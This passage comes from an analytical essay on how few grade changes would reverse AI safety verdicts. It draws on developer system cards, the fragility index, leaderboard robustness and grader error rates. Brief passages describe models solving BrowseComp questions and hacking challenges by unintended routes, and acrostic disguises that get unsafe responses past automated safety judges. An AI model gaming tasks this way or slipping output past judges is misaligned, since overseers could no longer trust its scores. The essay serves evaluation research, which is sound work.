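Calculating the exact margin requires the tasks' weights and scores, but the average alone limits how large it can be. The tasks' contributions add up to 0.604, so with n tasks at least one contributes 0.604/n or more. Regrading that task to zero brings the average below 0.6 if its contribution is larger than the gap between the average and 0.6, which is at most 0.0045 after allowing for rounding. This condition holds for any suite of up to about 130 tasks, whatever the weights. The tasks are small research projects in a handful of subject areas, so the suite very probably has fewer than 130 and a margin of 1. A partial regrade could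 also be enough, since with 20 equally weighted tasks, one task's score would only have to fall by a little over 0.08.

Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, and for dangerous capabilities it generally counted the best score. If a second snapshot also exceeded 0.6, both scores would have to fall for the verdict to change, though a single mistake in a task's grader could lower both.

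In the virology trial, PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Anthropic had registered in advance that it would treat either of two results as an important warning sign: scores more than twice as high with the model's help, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

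The assisted group's mean score was 0.668, which implies a control mean of about 0.339. For the ratio to exceed 2, the assisted mean had to rise by about 0.010 or the control mean had to fall by about 0.005. With ten people in the control group, marking one protocol down by 0.05 or 0.06 would have been enough. Regrading a single control protocol to zero could push the ratio past 2 in any control group of up to about 55 people. A different set of volunteers could easily have moved the ratio by more than that.

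The count of critical failures had a larger margin. The average would have had to fall by more than 1.3 per person, or about 7% of all grades. For ten assisted participants, that means 14 of 180 grades. But because either warning sign was sufficient, the whole trial's margin is the smaller one, from the scores.

Anthropic considers both thresholds very conservative because even one critical failure would probably ruin a real attempt. It says it may revise them.

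The decision rule for the six computational biology tasks is missing from the record. The model exceeded the lower-bound threshold on three tasks, yet Anthropic's summary describes it as below the rule-out threshold for the set. If the model must exceed the threshold on all six before the rule-out fails, three more scores would have to change to reverse the verdict. If a majority is enough, only one would. If one task is enough, the rule-out had already failed, and three scores would have to be corrected to restore it.

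In one test, models had to design DNA fragments for ten pathogens. A model reaches the threshold if its design for even one pathogen would both assemble correctly and evade multiple screening methods. No model produced a design that did both, so the verdict was favourable, but grading one pathogen differently would have reversed it.

Sometimes the verdict can change without any grade changing, because it depends on whether the best score or the mean score counts. In one task from another research suite, a model had to write software that helps a weaker model perform better. The first model's best attempt scored 0.975, above the threshold of 0.9, but its mean score was below the threshold.

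### How Anthropic decided

By this point Anthropic's autonomy benchmarks could rule out very little, because the model had crossed most of the thresholds in the first research suite and narrowly crossed the one in the second. So the company also relied on a survey of 18 technical staff, recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. The staff spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research work.

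The survey's rule supported a rule-out if fewer than half the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None of the 18 participants thought it could automate a junior researcher, so nine would have had to change their minds to reverse that result. The median productivity estimate was a 100% improvement, or twofold. The margin for productivity depends on the individual estimates. Their mean was 220%, so some participants must have given very high figures.

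The margin of nine out of 18 is by far the largest in this part of the card, but it is also the hardest to interpret because the answers are opinions, with no reference grade to check them against. The participants work for the same company and use the same tool, so whatever misleads one of them may mislead the rest. Two of them, with significant caveats, described the model as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher.

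Every later stage involved judgement. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team wrote up the findings, a separate team criticised them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided. They drew on general impressions of how the model handled long projects, and on outside experts. Anthropic concedes that the rule-out on biological weapons was "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like".

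The counts therefore did not determine the overall verdict, which was favourable even though the second research suite's result was unfavourable.

The two executives reached their decision by discussion, so nobody can calculate what they would have decided if the model had solved 23 problems instead of 21. A sceptic could fairly say that the numbers above come from intermediate results that did not bind anyone.

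But Anthropic used those results as premises in its argument. A margin of 1 or 2 items is a sign that a premise is weak, so decision-makers should treat 0.604 and 0.596 as practically the same result and look for other evidence. Anthropic reasoned in much this way when it noted that the model had "just barely reached" its thresholds and then turned to the survey.

The same reasoning has to apply to narrow passes and narrow fails. If a company treats a narrow pass as a pass and a narrow fail as inconclusive, its verdicts will nearly always be favourable. In this case the model scored just under the threshold on SWE-bench and just over it on the research suite, and Anthropic set the second result aside after further inquiry. One card is not enough to establish a habit, and the SWE-bench result had little bearing on the release. If companies printed margins beside such results, readers could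 track how each company treats close calls over several releases.

### Buffer zones

Developers can handle close results more formally by setting two thresholds instead of one. Anthropic does this for a set of long virology tasks, in which an agent works through steps towards acquiring, designing and synthesising a virus. A score below 50% rules out the ability relevant to Level 3, a score above 80% rules it in, and anything in between calls for more evaluation. Opus 4.5 scored 84.5% on one task and 91.2% on the other, both above the upper threshold.

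The company with 500 prompts could combine its two rules in the same way. It would pass a system with up to 16 unsafe responses, test further at 17 to 25, and fail it at 26 or more. With 12 unsafe responses recorded, changing five grades from safe to unsafe would lead to more testing, and changing 14 would lead to a fail.

With a buffer between pass and fail, a result that crosses the nearest threshold by mistake leads to extra testing instead of a release that should not have happened. The result can still be just as close to that threshold. The buffer only helps if the company has committed to a particular kind of further test. Otherwise, the company can decide for itself what to do with results in the middle zone.

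### Eleven of twelve hacking challenges

Google's framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets lower alert thresholds, meant to warn that a model could reach a critical level before the next assessment.

In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and met the alert threshold. Google then tested the model on 13 newer challenges that simulate an attack from beginning to end. It completed none, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level.

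Readers can't compute the alert's margin because Google doesn't state the threshold as a number. If the threshold was 11 challenges, one fewer solution would have cancelled the alert, and if it was 7, five fewer would have. Two of the 11 solutions used shortcuts that the designers hadn't intended. Experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, and counted them to be cautious. If the threshold was 10 or 11, excluding both would have cancelled the alert.

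The definition of "solved" also makes the margin lopsided, because a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds even once. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge, so even with a 1% chance of success per attempt, it would solve a challenge about 53% of the time. A reviewer would have to overturn every successful attempt to change a challenge from solved to unsolved, but only one failed attempt to change it from unsolved to solved.

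The score of 0 out of 13 is vulnerable to that kind of error. If the model also had 75 attempts at each of these challenges, the score summarises 975 failures, and one overlooked success would make it 1 out of 13. It is unclear whether that would have mattered, because the report gives no number of solved challenges that corresponds to the critical level, and cybersecurity experts decide after reviewing the results.

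Some tests have no margin to measure. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness (working out and using facts about its own setting) and 1 of 4 on stealth, but Google regards this research as exploratory and has not tied the scores to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

### Verdicts in 2026

Since then, developers have moved further from verdicts based on counts. In February 2025, Google said its early-warning tests had a specific alert threshold. Under the April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an alert threshold may also draw on expert assessments and other sources of information. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

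The April version also allows Google to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, provided that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable, since an alert that every new model triggers soon stops being informative. But a margin is the distance between a result and a threshold, so if Google changes the threshold after the result is in, outsiders would need to know both the old and new thresholds to interpret the margin.

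The same revision added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks that may appear below the critical levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes assessments against both kinds of level, along with "holistic" assessments of the risks from automated AI research and from loss of control. It reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. That finding concerns a whole company's progress and is not based on a list of graded items.

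In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI based the conclusion on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, and the announcement contains no item counts. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

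A few wrong grades do less damage when a developer says it cannot rule out a capability and adds safeguards, because it has already acted as if the model had that capability. Wrong grades are more dangerous when a developer rules a capability out by a margin of two problems and leaves the safeguards off.

Anthropic took a similar approach to autonomy. In the Opus 4.5 card, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Each report would argue that the model is unlikely to cause harm by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic expected that its tests for AI R&D-4 would then no longer be decisive. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 links to such a report, published on 10 February.

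Graded items still matter once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, because the release then depends on how well the safeguards work. For example, in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, tests of the model without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology, but Meta put the risk remaining after mitigations at "moderate or lower". Its scorecard includes the rates at which the model refuses requests for help with serious cyberattacks and with social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). Each refusal rate comes from a set of prompts and a grader, much as in the running example, so readers can compute a margin if the developer states a limit and the number of prompts.

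### What developers publish about each item

All these documents mostly report totals rather than grades for each item. A total is enough to work out the margin when the result is a simple count with a stated limit, such as 21 of 45, but rarely otherwise. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Anthropic describes 15 web-hacking challenges, 22 in cryptography and 4 on networks, but its chart captions give 13, 18 and 6. In the virology results, it reports that Opus 4.5's 0.845 exceeded an earlier model's 0.89, which is impossible. Google mentions five stealth tests in one passage and four in another. These errors may not have affected any decision, but without item grades a reader can't tell which figure to use.

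Readers could check whether a few items would have changed a verdict if the developer published each item's identifier, its grade from every run, any weight it carried, and the exact decision rule, including how ties are handled. Hardly any of this is sensitive. The SWE-bench problems are public, and a list of anonymous protocol scores would not reveal how to build a virus. Where the prompts themselves are dangerous, a developer can publish numbered grades and withhold the text.

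A correction to the Opus 4.6 card reports that an improved check, run after release, found three more cases in which the model had solved questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, by an unintended route. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent setup and re-marked the three answers as incorrect, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. These few details are enough for readers to calculate that one grade is worth about 0.08 of a percentage point, and so how many more corrections would bring the score to any given threshold.

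## The fragility index and other counts of what would overturn a result

In 2014 Walsh and colleagues proposed the fragility index, the smallest number of patients in a clinical trial whose outcomes would have to change for a statistically significant result to lose its significance. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. The fragility index is therefore the margin of victory when the decision rule is a significance test.

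### One trial, patient by patient

Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024), in *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, describe an invented trial with 50 patients in each group. Treatment succeeds for 40 patients and fails for 10 in the experimental group, and succeeds for 26 and fails for 24 in the control group.

The usual test for such a table is Fisher's exact test. It takes the group sizes and the total of 34 failures as given, and finds how often chance alone would divide the failures so unevenly. The probability of exactly 10 and 24 is C(50, 10) × C(50, 24) / C(100, 34). The p-value is the sum of that probability and those of all divisions that are no more likely. Changing patients in the experimental group from success to failure, one at a time, has this effect:

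| Patients changed | Failures, experimental group | Failures, control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 11 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 12 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 13 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 14 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 0.063 |

The fourth change takes the p-value above 0.05, so the index is 4.

If the changes are from failure to success in the control group, five are needed, because after four the p-value is still just under 0.05. This matters because Walsh and colleagues add events only to the group that has fewer of them. Their procedure gives 4 if "event" means a failure and 5 if it means a success. Lin and Chu (2022), in *Assessing and visualizing fragility of clinical results with binary outcomes in R*, avoid the problem by allowing changes in both groups and in both directions. If f₀ and f₁ are the numbers of events added to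 the two groups (negative if events are taken away), their index for a significant result is

FI = min { |f₀| + |f₁| : p(f₀, f₁) ≥ 0.05 }.

For a result that is not significant, the inequality is reversed.

Published trials often have small fragility indices. Itaya, Isobe and colleagues (2022), in *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19*, found a median index of 4 across 47 trials. The median was 2.5 for the 36 drug trials and 119 for the five vaccine trials, which were mostly very large. Suresh, Go and colleagues (2024), in *The fragility index*, found a median of 2 across 123 trials of treatments for head and neck cancer.

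In 42 of those cancer trials the index was 0, meaning that a result the trialists had reported as significant was not significant under Fisher's test. A margin cannot be 0 under the rule that produced the verdict, so the reviewers must have applied a different rule from the trialists. Lin and Chu recommend using the test named in the trial's protocol, and warn that trying several tests could lead to "fragility-hacking".

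### Lost patients and ungraded items

Many trials lose touch with some patients before recording their outcomes. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of patients lost equalled or exceeded the fragility index in 71 of the 123 cancer trials (57.7%). They advise physicians to be wary when losses exceed the index, because the result might not have been significant if every patient had been followed up.

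The 57.7% makes the problem look more common than it is, because the 71 trials include all 42 with an index of 0, which would count even if they had lost no patients. Of the other 81 trials, 29 (36%) lost at least as many patients as their index.

Oeding and colleagues object to comparing the fragility index with the number of patients lost to follow-up. Changing a patient's outcome removes a success and adds a failure, but finding a lost patient only adds one outcome. In their example, the index is four and the lost patients are divided equally between the groups. Four lost patients could raise the p-value to at most 0.023, and it would take eight to make the result nonsignificant.

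Safety evaluations also lose items, for example when a response is cut off, a test environment crashes, or a judge model returns no usable grade. For a single system with a limit on unsafe responses, an evaluator can compare the number of ungraded items directly with the number of further unsafe responses the rule allows. Suppose the company with 500 prompts gets no grade for 10 responses, and its grader marks 12 of the other 490 unsafe. Even if all 10 were unsafe, the total would be 22, and the system would pass under the limit of 25. Under the exact bound, which allows 16, five unsafe responses among the 10 would turn the pass into a fail. The warning from Oeding and colleagues applies again when an evaluator compares two systems with a significance test.

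Testing the worst case is reasonable here because items may not go missing at random. If a judge model declined to grade the most harmful responses, the missing items would be unsafe more often than the graded ones.

### The case against the index

*Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it* (Schröder, Muensterer and Oetzmann von Sochaczewski, 2022) argues that the index is just a transformed p-value. The two had a rank correlation of −0.71 across 87 publications on children's surgery. The index is also coarser than the p-value, since results with an index of 1 had p-values from 0.003 to 0.039.

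Their other complaint is that the index depends on sample size. Trialists usually recruit just enough patients to detect the smallest difference that would matter, so successful trials tend to have p-values a little below 0.05. A low index is a normal result of planning trials this way. The index also penalizes small trials with large effects. Schröder and colleagues cite two hypothetical trials with p-values of about 0.02. In the smaller one, 1 of 100 treated patients and 9 of 100 controls have a bad outcome. In the larger one, the figures are 200 of 4,000 and 250 of 4,000. The treatment cuts the risk by 89% in the small trial and by 20% in the large one, but the fragility index is 1 for the small trial and 9 for the large one.

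Researchers also have no agreed cutoff below which a trial counts as fragile. Oeding and colleagues complain that reviewers in orthopaedics reach the same alarming conclusion whether the median index is one patient or seven.

Lin and Chu reply that some correlation with the p-value is inevitable, since the index is calculated from it, and that the index remains a useful supplement unless the correlation is close to 1 or −1. Researchers already report standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values together, although these are related too. This is a fair defence of the index as a way of presenting a result, but it is weaker as a claim about evidence, because anyone with the two-by-two table can calculate both the index and the p-value.

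### Likely changes and typical cases

A separate objection is that the index may depend on changes that would hardly ever happen, or on a few unusual patients. *Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second problem with a simulated trial in which 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 controls have an event. The difference is not significant (p = 0.49), but it would be if seven of the 15 controls who had an event had not had one. Those 15 people make up 1.9% of the trial.

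Statisticians have proposed a remedy for each problem. Baer and colleagues restricted the index to changes with a probability of at least some chosen value q. Alexander and colleagues later added a version for typical cases, defined as the smallest k for which more than half of all possible groups of k patients could reverse the result if some or all of the group had different outcomes.

They apply both indices to a study of 1,629 smokers. Of the 428 who quit, 102 later died, compared with 216 of the 1,201 who continued, which oddly suggests that quitting is harmful (p = 0.01). The ordinary index is 6, and the six people whose outcomes would have to change all quit and died. The typical-case index is 21.

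Adjusting for years of smoking removes the significance, and the indices then count the changes needed to restore it. Ten are enough if any change is allowed, but 30 are needed if each must have a probability of at least 0.9. Only 33 people in the study could supply such changes. A random group would have to contain 1,517 of the 1,629 participants before it was more likely than not to include enough of those 33. A typical-case index can therefore be very large simply because few participants could supply the changes needed.

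Alexander and colleagues also apply their measures to the US presidential election of 2000, which involves no significance test. Al Gore would have won if 538 more people in Florida had voted for him. A random group of registered American voters would need about 30,000 people to have a better than even chance of including 538 Floridians who had not voted for president.

### A fixed threshold on a fixed set of items

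A safety verdict that compares a count with a fixed limit is more like an election than a clinical trial. The objection that the fragility index repeats other numbers applies fully here, because the margin is just the distance between the count and the limit. It adds no evidence of safety. But these verdicts have no p-value that already provides the same information, and a published rate such as "2.4% unsafe" doesn't show how many individual grades the verdict depends on. The margin gives that number, so a reviewer knows how many items to look for.

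The objection about unlikely changes is weaker for graded items. A patient's death is seldom a recording error, so the fragility index mostly counts events that could have gone differently. The margin counts labels that could be wrong even if the response stays the same, and graders do mislabel responses. Their error rate is a separate question, and it also determines whether small tests are at a disadvantage, because a shorter test has a smaller margin but also fewer labels that could be wrong.

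The typical-case measure quantifies the difference between passes and fails. For the pass with 12 unsafe responses, the typical-case margin under the limit of 25 is 14, the same as the ordinary margin, because about 71% of all possible groups of 14 items contain only safe responses. For a fail with 30 unsafe responses, the ordinary margin is only 5, but a random group would need 77 items to be more likely than not to include at least five of the 30.

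Restricting the margin to plausible grade changes can be just as informative. Suppose a reviewer finds that 480 of the 488 safe responses are refusals that nobody could reasonably call unsafe, and the other eight are borderline. If all eight grades were wrong, the system would still pass under the limit of 25, but changing any five of those grades would reverse the verdict under the exact bound.

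The complaint about economical trials does apply to AI evaluations when the pass rule is a statistical bound. If no responses are unsafe, a test needs at least 59 prompts to bring the exact 95% upper bound below 5%. A tester who uses exactly 59 therefore gets a margin of 1 by design. That margin is little evidence of the quality of the work, though one overlooked unsafe response would still overturn the pass.

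### Removing observations

The measures so far all involve changing outcomes or grades. The breakdown point, from robust statistics, instead measures how much of the data can be replaced with arbitrary values before an estimate can become arbitrarily wrong. Replacing a single value can do this to an average, while a median can withstand the replacement of almost half the values.

An average of safe and unsafe grades always lies between 0% and 100%, so for verdicts the useful version is the smallest share of observations that must be replaced to reverse the decision. Alexander and colleagues point out that for a two-by-two table, this share is the fragility index divided by the sample size. For the company's 500 prompts, it is 14/500, or 2.8%.

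Other researchers delete observations instead of replacing them. Deletion addresses a different concern, that some records should never have counted or that a few unusual ones account for the whole conclusion. Under a simple count rule, it is easy to see which deletions would change the result most, because all safe items have the same effect. In a ranking built from votes comparing many models, each vote can have a different effect, and the number of combinations is enormous, with about 1.65 billion ways to delete just two of 57,477 votes.

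### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer. Its operators turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score θ and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

The published scores are those that make the recorded votes most probable.

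Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, look for the few votes whose removal would change the order at the top. They first fit scores to all the votes. For a pair of models, they then estimate how much the gap between the two scores would change if each vote counted slightly less. They add up these effects for the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, delete those votes, and refit the scores. To test whether the top five can change, they compare models inside it with models outside it, starting with the closest pair. This takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

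Adding up the effects of separate votes gives only an approximate estimate, but the last step recalculates the ranking exactly, so every reversal that Huang and colleagues report is real. Their search can miss a smaller set of votes that matter only in combination, so its results are upper limits on the removal margin.

On Chatbot Arena, deleting 2 of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five. In both of the votes that swapped the top two, a user had preferred the answer of a much weaker model, once on packaging Python code and once on programming projects for a student's CV. Such upsets strongly affect the scores because the Bradley–Terry model assigns them a very low probability. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it favoured the stronger model's answer both times.

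The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert human judges, was much harder to overturn. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%). Huang and colleagues think the expert judges and better questions probably explain the difference. It may also matter that MT-bench compared only six models, while Chatbot Arena's top two were close relatives. When Huang and colleagues removed the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required 38 deletions instead of two. In historical NBA results, deleting 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top-ranked team, which suggests that close contests produce this fragility whatever the quality of the judging.

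Removing votes at random is much less likely to change the leader. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other datasets, the leader never changed. The two-vote result therefore shows that the top two models were almost tied, and that calling one of them "the best model" claimed too much. It doesn't show that the ranking was wrong or that ordinary noise would often change it.

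Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that allows for sampling error by having models share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. This ranking was only somewhat more robust, as 29 deletions were enough to change which models shared first place.

A safety evaluator may find the list of influential records more useful than their number. When a verdict depends on weights or a fitted statistical model, a reviewer can use the search to find the few items most worth reading.

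### Ten leaderboards

Oh (2026), in *Position*, removes whole datasets instead of single votes. Many benchmarks combine results from several datasets or subjects into one average, and developers often describe the model with the best average as "state of the art". Oh argues that readers take this to mean more than a slightly better average, and tests three things they might assume about a model that ranks above another:

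| Assumption | Measure | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is meaningful | Average lead per dataset, divided by the standard deviation of the leads | 0.2 or less |
| The model usually wins | Share of datasets on which it does better | 60% or less |
| The ranking is stable | Smallest share of datasets whose removal reverses the ranking (Oh's breakdown point) | 20% or less |

Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on one dataset and by 1 point on another, and loses by 1 point on each of the other six. A leads by 0.6 points on average. But the comparison fails all three tests, because A's average lead is only 0.16 standard deviations, A wins on only a quarter of the datasets, and removing the 10-point dataset (12.5% of the eight) puts B ahead.

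Oh applied the tests to every pair of leading models, usually the top 20, on ten public leaderboards for language, vision, speech and other tasks. The fragility rate, the share of pairs that fail at least one test, ranged from 39.5% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, to 74.7% on a set of forecasting tasks. It was above half on six of the ten leaderboards. Scoring the same forecasts by absolute error, which gives large mistakes less weight than squared error does, lowered the rate from 74.7% to 61.5%.

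These rates depend heavily on how Oh defines failure. A pair counts as fragile if it fails any one test, and the stability test allows many removals on a large benchmark. On MMLU, a ranking fails if removing 11 well-chosen subjects out of 57 reverses it, although many people would call a ranking that survived ten removals fairly solid. On a leaderboard with eight datasets, a ranking fails only if removing a single dataset reverses it. Readers can therefore more safely treat the rates as evidence that averages hide uneven performance than as the share of rankings that are wrong.

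Oh also found that the failure rates on MMLU were about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57. This is consistent with the fact that margins tend to grow as evaluators add items, because Oh measures a share of the datasets, and a lead that is uneven across a few subjects is often just as uneven across many.

Evaluators can also check whether a safety verdict changes when they remove a whole group of prompts. Suppose that the company's 500 prompts cover ten hazards with 50 prompts each, and that the grader marks 30 responses unsafe, 10 of them on one hazard. The system fails the 5% limit. Without that hazard, it would have 20 unsafe responses in 450, or 4.4%, and would pass. This comparison shows where the problem is, which neither the overall rate nor the ordinary margin of 5 reveals. It does not justify discarding the hazard, which may be the most important finding of the test.

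### Choosing a measure

Most of these measures assume the worst case, but they differ in what they change and in which conclusion they test.

| Measure | What changes | Conclusion tested | Worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Grades in a fixed set of items | Any verdict with a stated rule | Yes |
| Fragility index | Patients' outcomes | Statistical significance | Yes |
| Index for likely changes | Outcomes, where a change is probable enough | Usually statistical significance | Yes, among the allowed changes |
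| Typical-case index | Outcomes within a random group | Usually statistical significance | For the changes, but not for the choice of group |
| Breakdown point of a decision | Observations, by replacement | The decision of a test | Yes |
| Removal margin | Items, by deletion | Any verdict with a stated rule | Yes |
| Search by Huang and colleagues | Votes, by deletion | Which models rank highest | Yes, but it can miss smaller sets |
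| Breakdown point used by Oh | Whole datasets, by deletion | Which of two models has the better average | Yes |
| Random deletion | Votes, by deletion | Which model ranks first | No |

The margin is the right count if the grader may have mislabelled responses. The removal margin is more relevant if some prompts may be invalid or may have leaked into the system's training data. For the 500 prompts with 12 unsafe responses, the margin under the 5% limit is 14 and the removal margin is 261, so a developer who reported only the removal margin would make the verdict look far more robust to grading errors than it is.

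## Wrong grades: how many are likely, and how many would matter

To interpret a margin, an evaluator needs to estimate how many grades are wrong and in which direction. If the margin is 5, one mistake in 500 responses can't reverse the result, but twenty could. In the running example, the grader flagged 12 of 500 responses as unsafe. If the company knows the grader's missed-failure rate and false-alarm rate, it can estimate how many responses were actually unsafe.

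### From the recorded rate to the true rate

Let p be the true unsafe rate, m the missed-failure rate and f the false-alarm rate. The grader flags the unsafe responses that it catches, which make up a share (1 − m)p of all responses, and it wrongly flags some safe ones, which make up a share f(1 − p). On average, the recorded unsafe rate r is the sum of these:

r = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p.

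Solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (1 − m − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same algebra to language models that grade other models' answers. The formula fails if m and f add up to 1, because the grader then flags safe and unsafe responses equally often and its grades contain no information.

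In the running example, r is 2.4%. Suppose the grader misses 30% of unsafe responses and never marks a safe response as unsafe. Then p is 0.024/0.7, or 3.4%, which is about 17 unsafe responses in 500. The stricter rule allows only 16, so its verdict changes to unfavourable, but the plain rule's verdict stands because it allows 25.

If we also assume a false-alarm rate of 1%, the estimate becomes 0.014/0.69, or 2.0% (about 10 responses), and the system passes under both rules. Such a small rate matters this much because nearly all the responses are safe.

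A company can convert the margin into a break-even error rate. If the grader raises no false alarms, a pass with u flagged responses and a margin of M reverses once the missed-failure rate reaches M/(u + M). This rate is 5/17, or 29%, under the stricter rule and 14/26, or 54%, under the plain one. The company may find it easier to judge whether its grader misses 29% of failures than whether a margin of 5 is large.

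### Errors that cancel

For a rule that counts unsafe responses, the true count equals the recorded count plus missed failures minus false alarms. A favourable verdict is therefore wrong only if missed failures outnumber false alarms by at least the margin. With a 30% missed-failure rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the company should expect about three missed failures and five false alarms. Those eight wrong grades exceed the stricter rule's margin of 5, but the verdict is still right because the recorded count is two too high.

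Published checks of graders often give enough detail to separate net error from total error. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses that a model judge had already graded. The judge missed 26 violations and raised about 10 false alarms, so about 36 grades were wrong, but its count of violations was only about 16 too low. The paper's figures imply about 194 truly unsafe responses, so the judge missed about 13% of violations. The paper instead reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, which is 26 divided by all 270 responses, and concludes that the judge misses one violation in ten. Using 9.6% in the correction formula would make the correction too small.

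A grader's errors may cancel on one system but not on another. They cancel when the true unsafe rate is f/(m + f), which is 3.2% for the grader above. This grader overstates the unsafe rate of systems below 3.2% and understates it for systems above. It records an average of 4.45% for a system whose true rate is at the 5% limit, and 14.8% for one whose true rate is 20%. A developer who checked this grader only on models below 3.2% would conclude that it was slightly too strict.

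For opposite grading errors to cancel, the items must also count equally. If weapons prompts carry more weight, a false alarm on an ordinary prompt does little to offset a missed failure on a weapons prompt.

### The chance of a reversal

The margin describes a worst case, not how likely a reversal is. Suppose each of the 500 grades has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The company's pass under the stricter rule has a margin of 5, and the chance that correcting the grades would reverse it is about 52%. Under the plain rule, the margin is 14 and the chance is about 1 in 2,000.

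An unfavourable verdict can have the same margin and a very different chance of reversal. With 30 flagged responses, the plain rule gives a fail with a margin of 5, but errors among the 470 "safe" grades only push the count further above the limit, and the chance of a reversal is below one in a million. (Real graders are usually wrong much more often about the responses they flag than about those they pass, so an evaluator should estimate the two groups separately.)

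These calculations assume that grading errors are independent. Suppose instead that 480 of the company's "safe" grades cover 24 styles of prompt, with 20 responses in each, and that each style has a 1% chance that all 20 responses are unsafe and the grader misses every one. The expected number of missed failures is 4.8, nearly the same as before. But the chance that at least one whole group is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21%, and one group is enough to reverse the verdict under either rule. The chance of reversal therefore rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 5 under the plain rule, but falls from about one half to about 1 in 5 under the stricter rule, where the expected number of errors was already close to the margin. Correlated errors raise the risk of reversal most when the margin seems well above the expected number of errors.

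Such groups occur in practice. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automated safety judges on four models' responses to Chinese prompts, many of them disguised in one of 21 ways. Two of the disguises used acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out the harmful content. All seven judges became worse at catching unsafe responses on both. The judges were weakest on these two disguises, where unsafe responses were also most common (1,722 of the 7,079 in the collection).

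### More graders and more items

An evaluator might hope to remove such errors by asking several judges and taking a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference grade was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, their votes are worth

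k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine gave the same answer, they were still wrong on about 9% of items.

Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less, because repetition removes random variation in its ratings but not its consistent errors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

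A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that mark a wrong answer as correct because they would have given the same answer. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, and sometimes those of models from the judge's own provider.

Neither of these studies of shared mistakes used safety grades, so their numbers may not carry over, but the structure of the problem does. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that collecting more items reduces sampling error but not the error from the choice of judge. In the running example, with 5,000 prompts and the same 2.4% flagged, the margin under the stricter rule is 105, and the break-even missed-failure rate rises from 29% to 47%. However many prompts the company adds, that rate cannot rise above 52%, because if a grader misses more than 52%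 of failures, a recorded rate of 2.4% means a true rate above 5%.

### How reliable safety judges are

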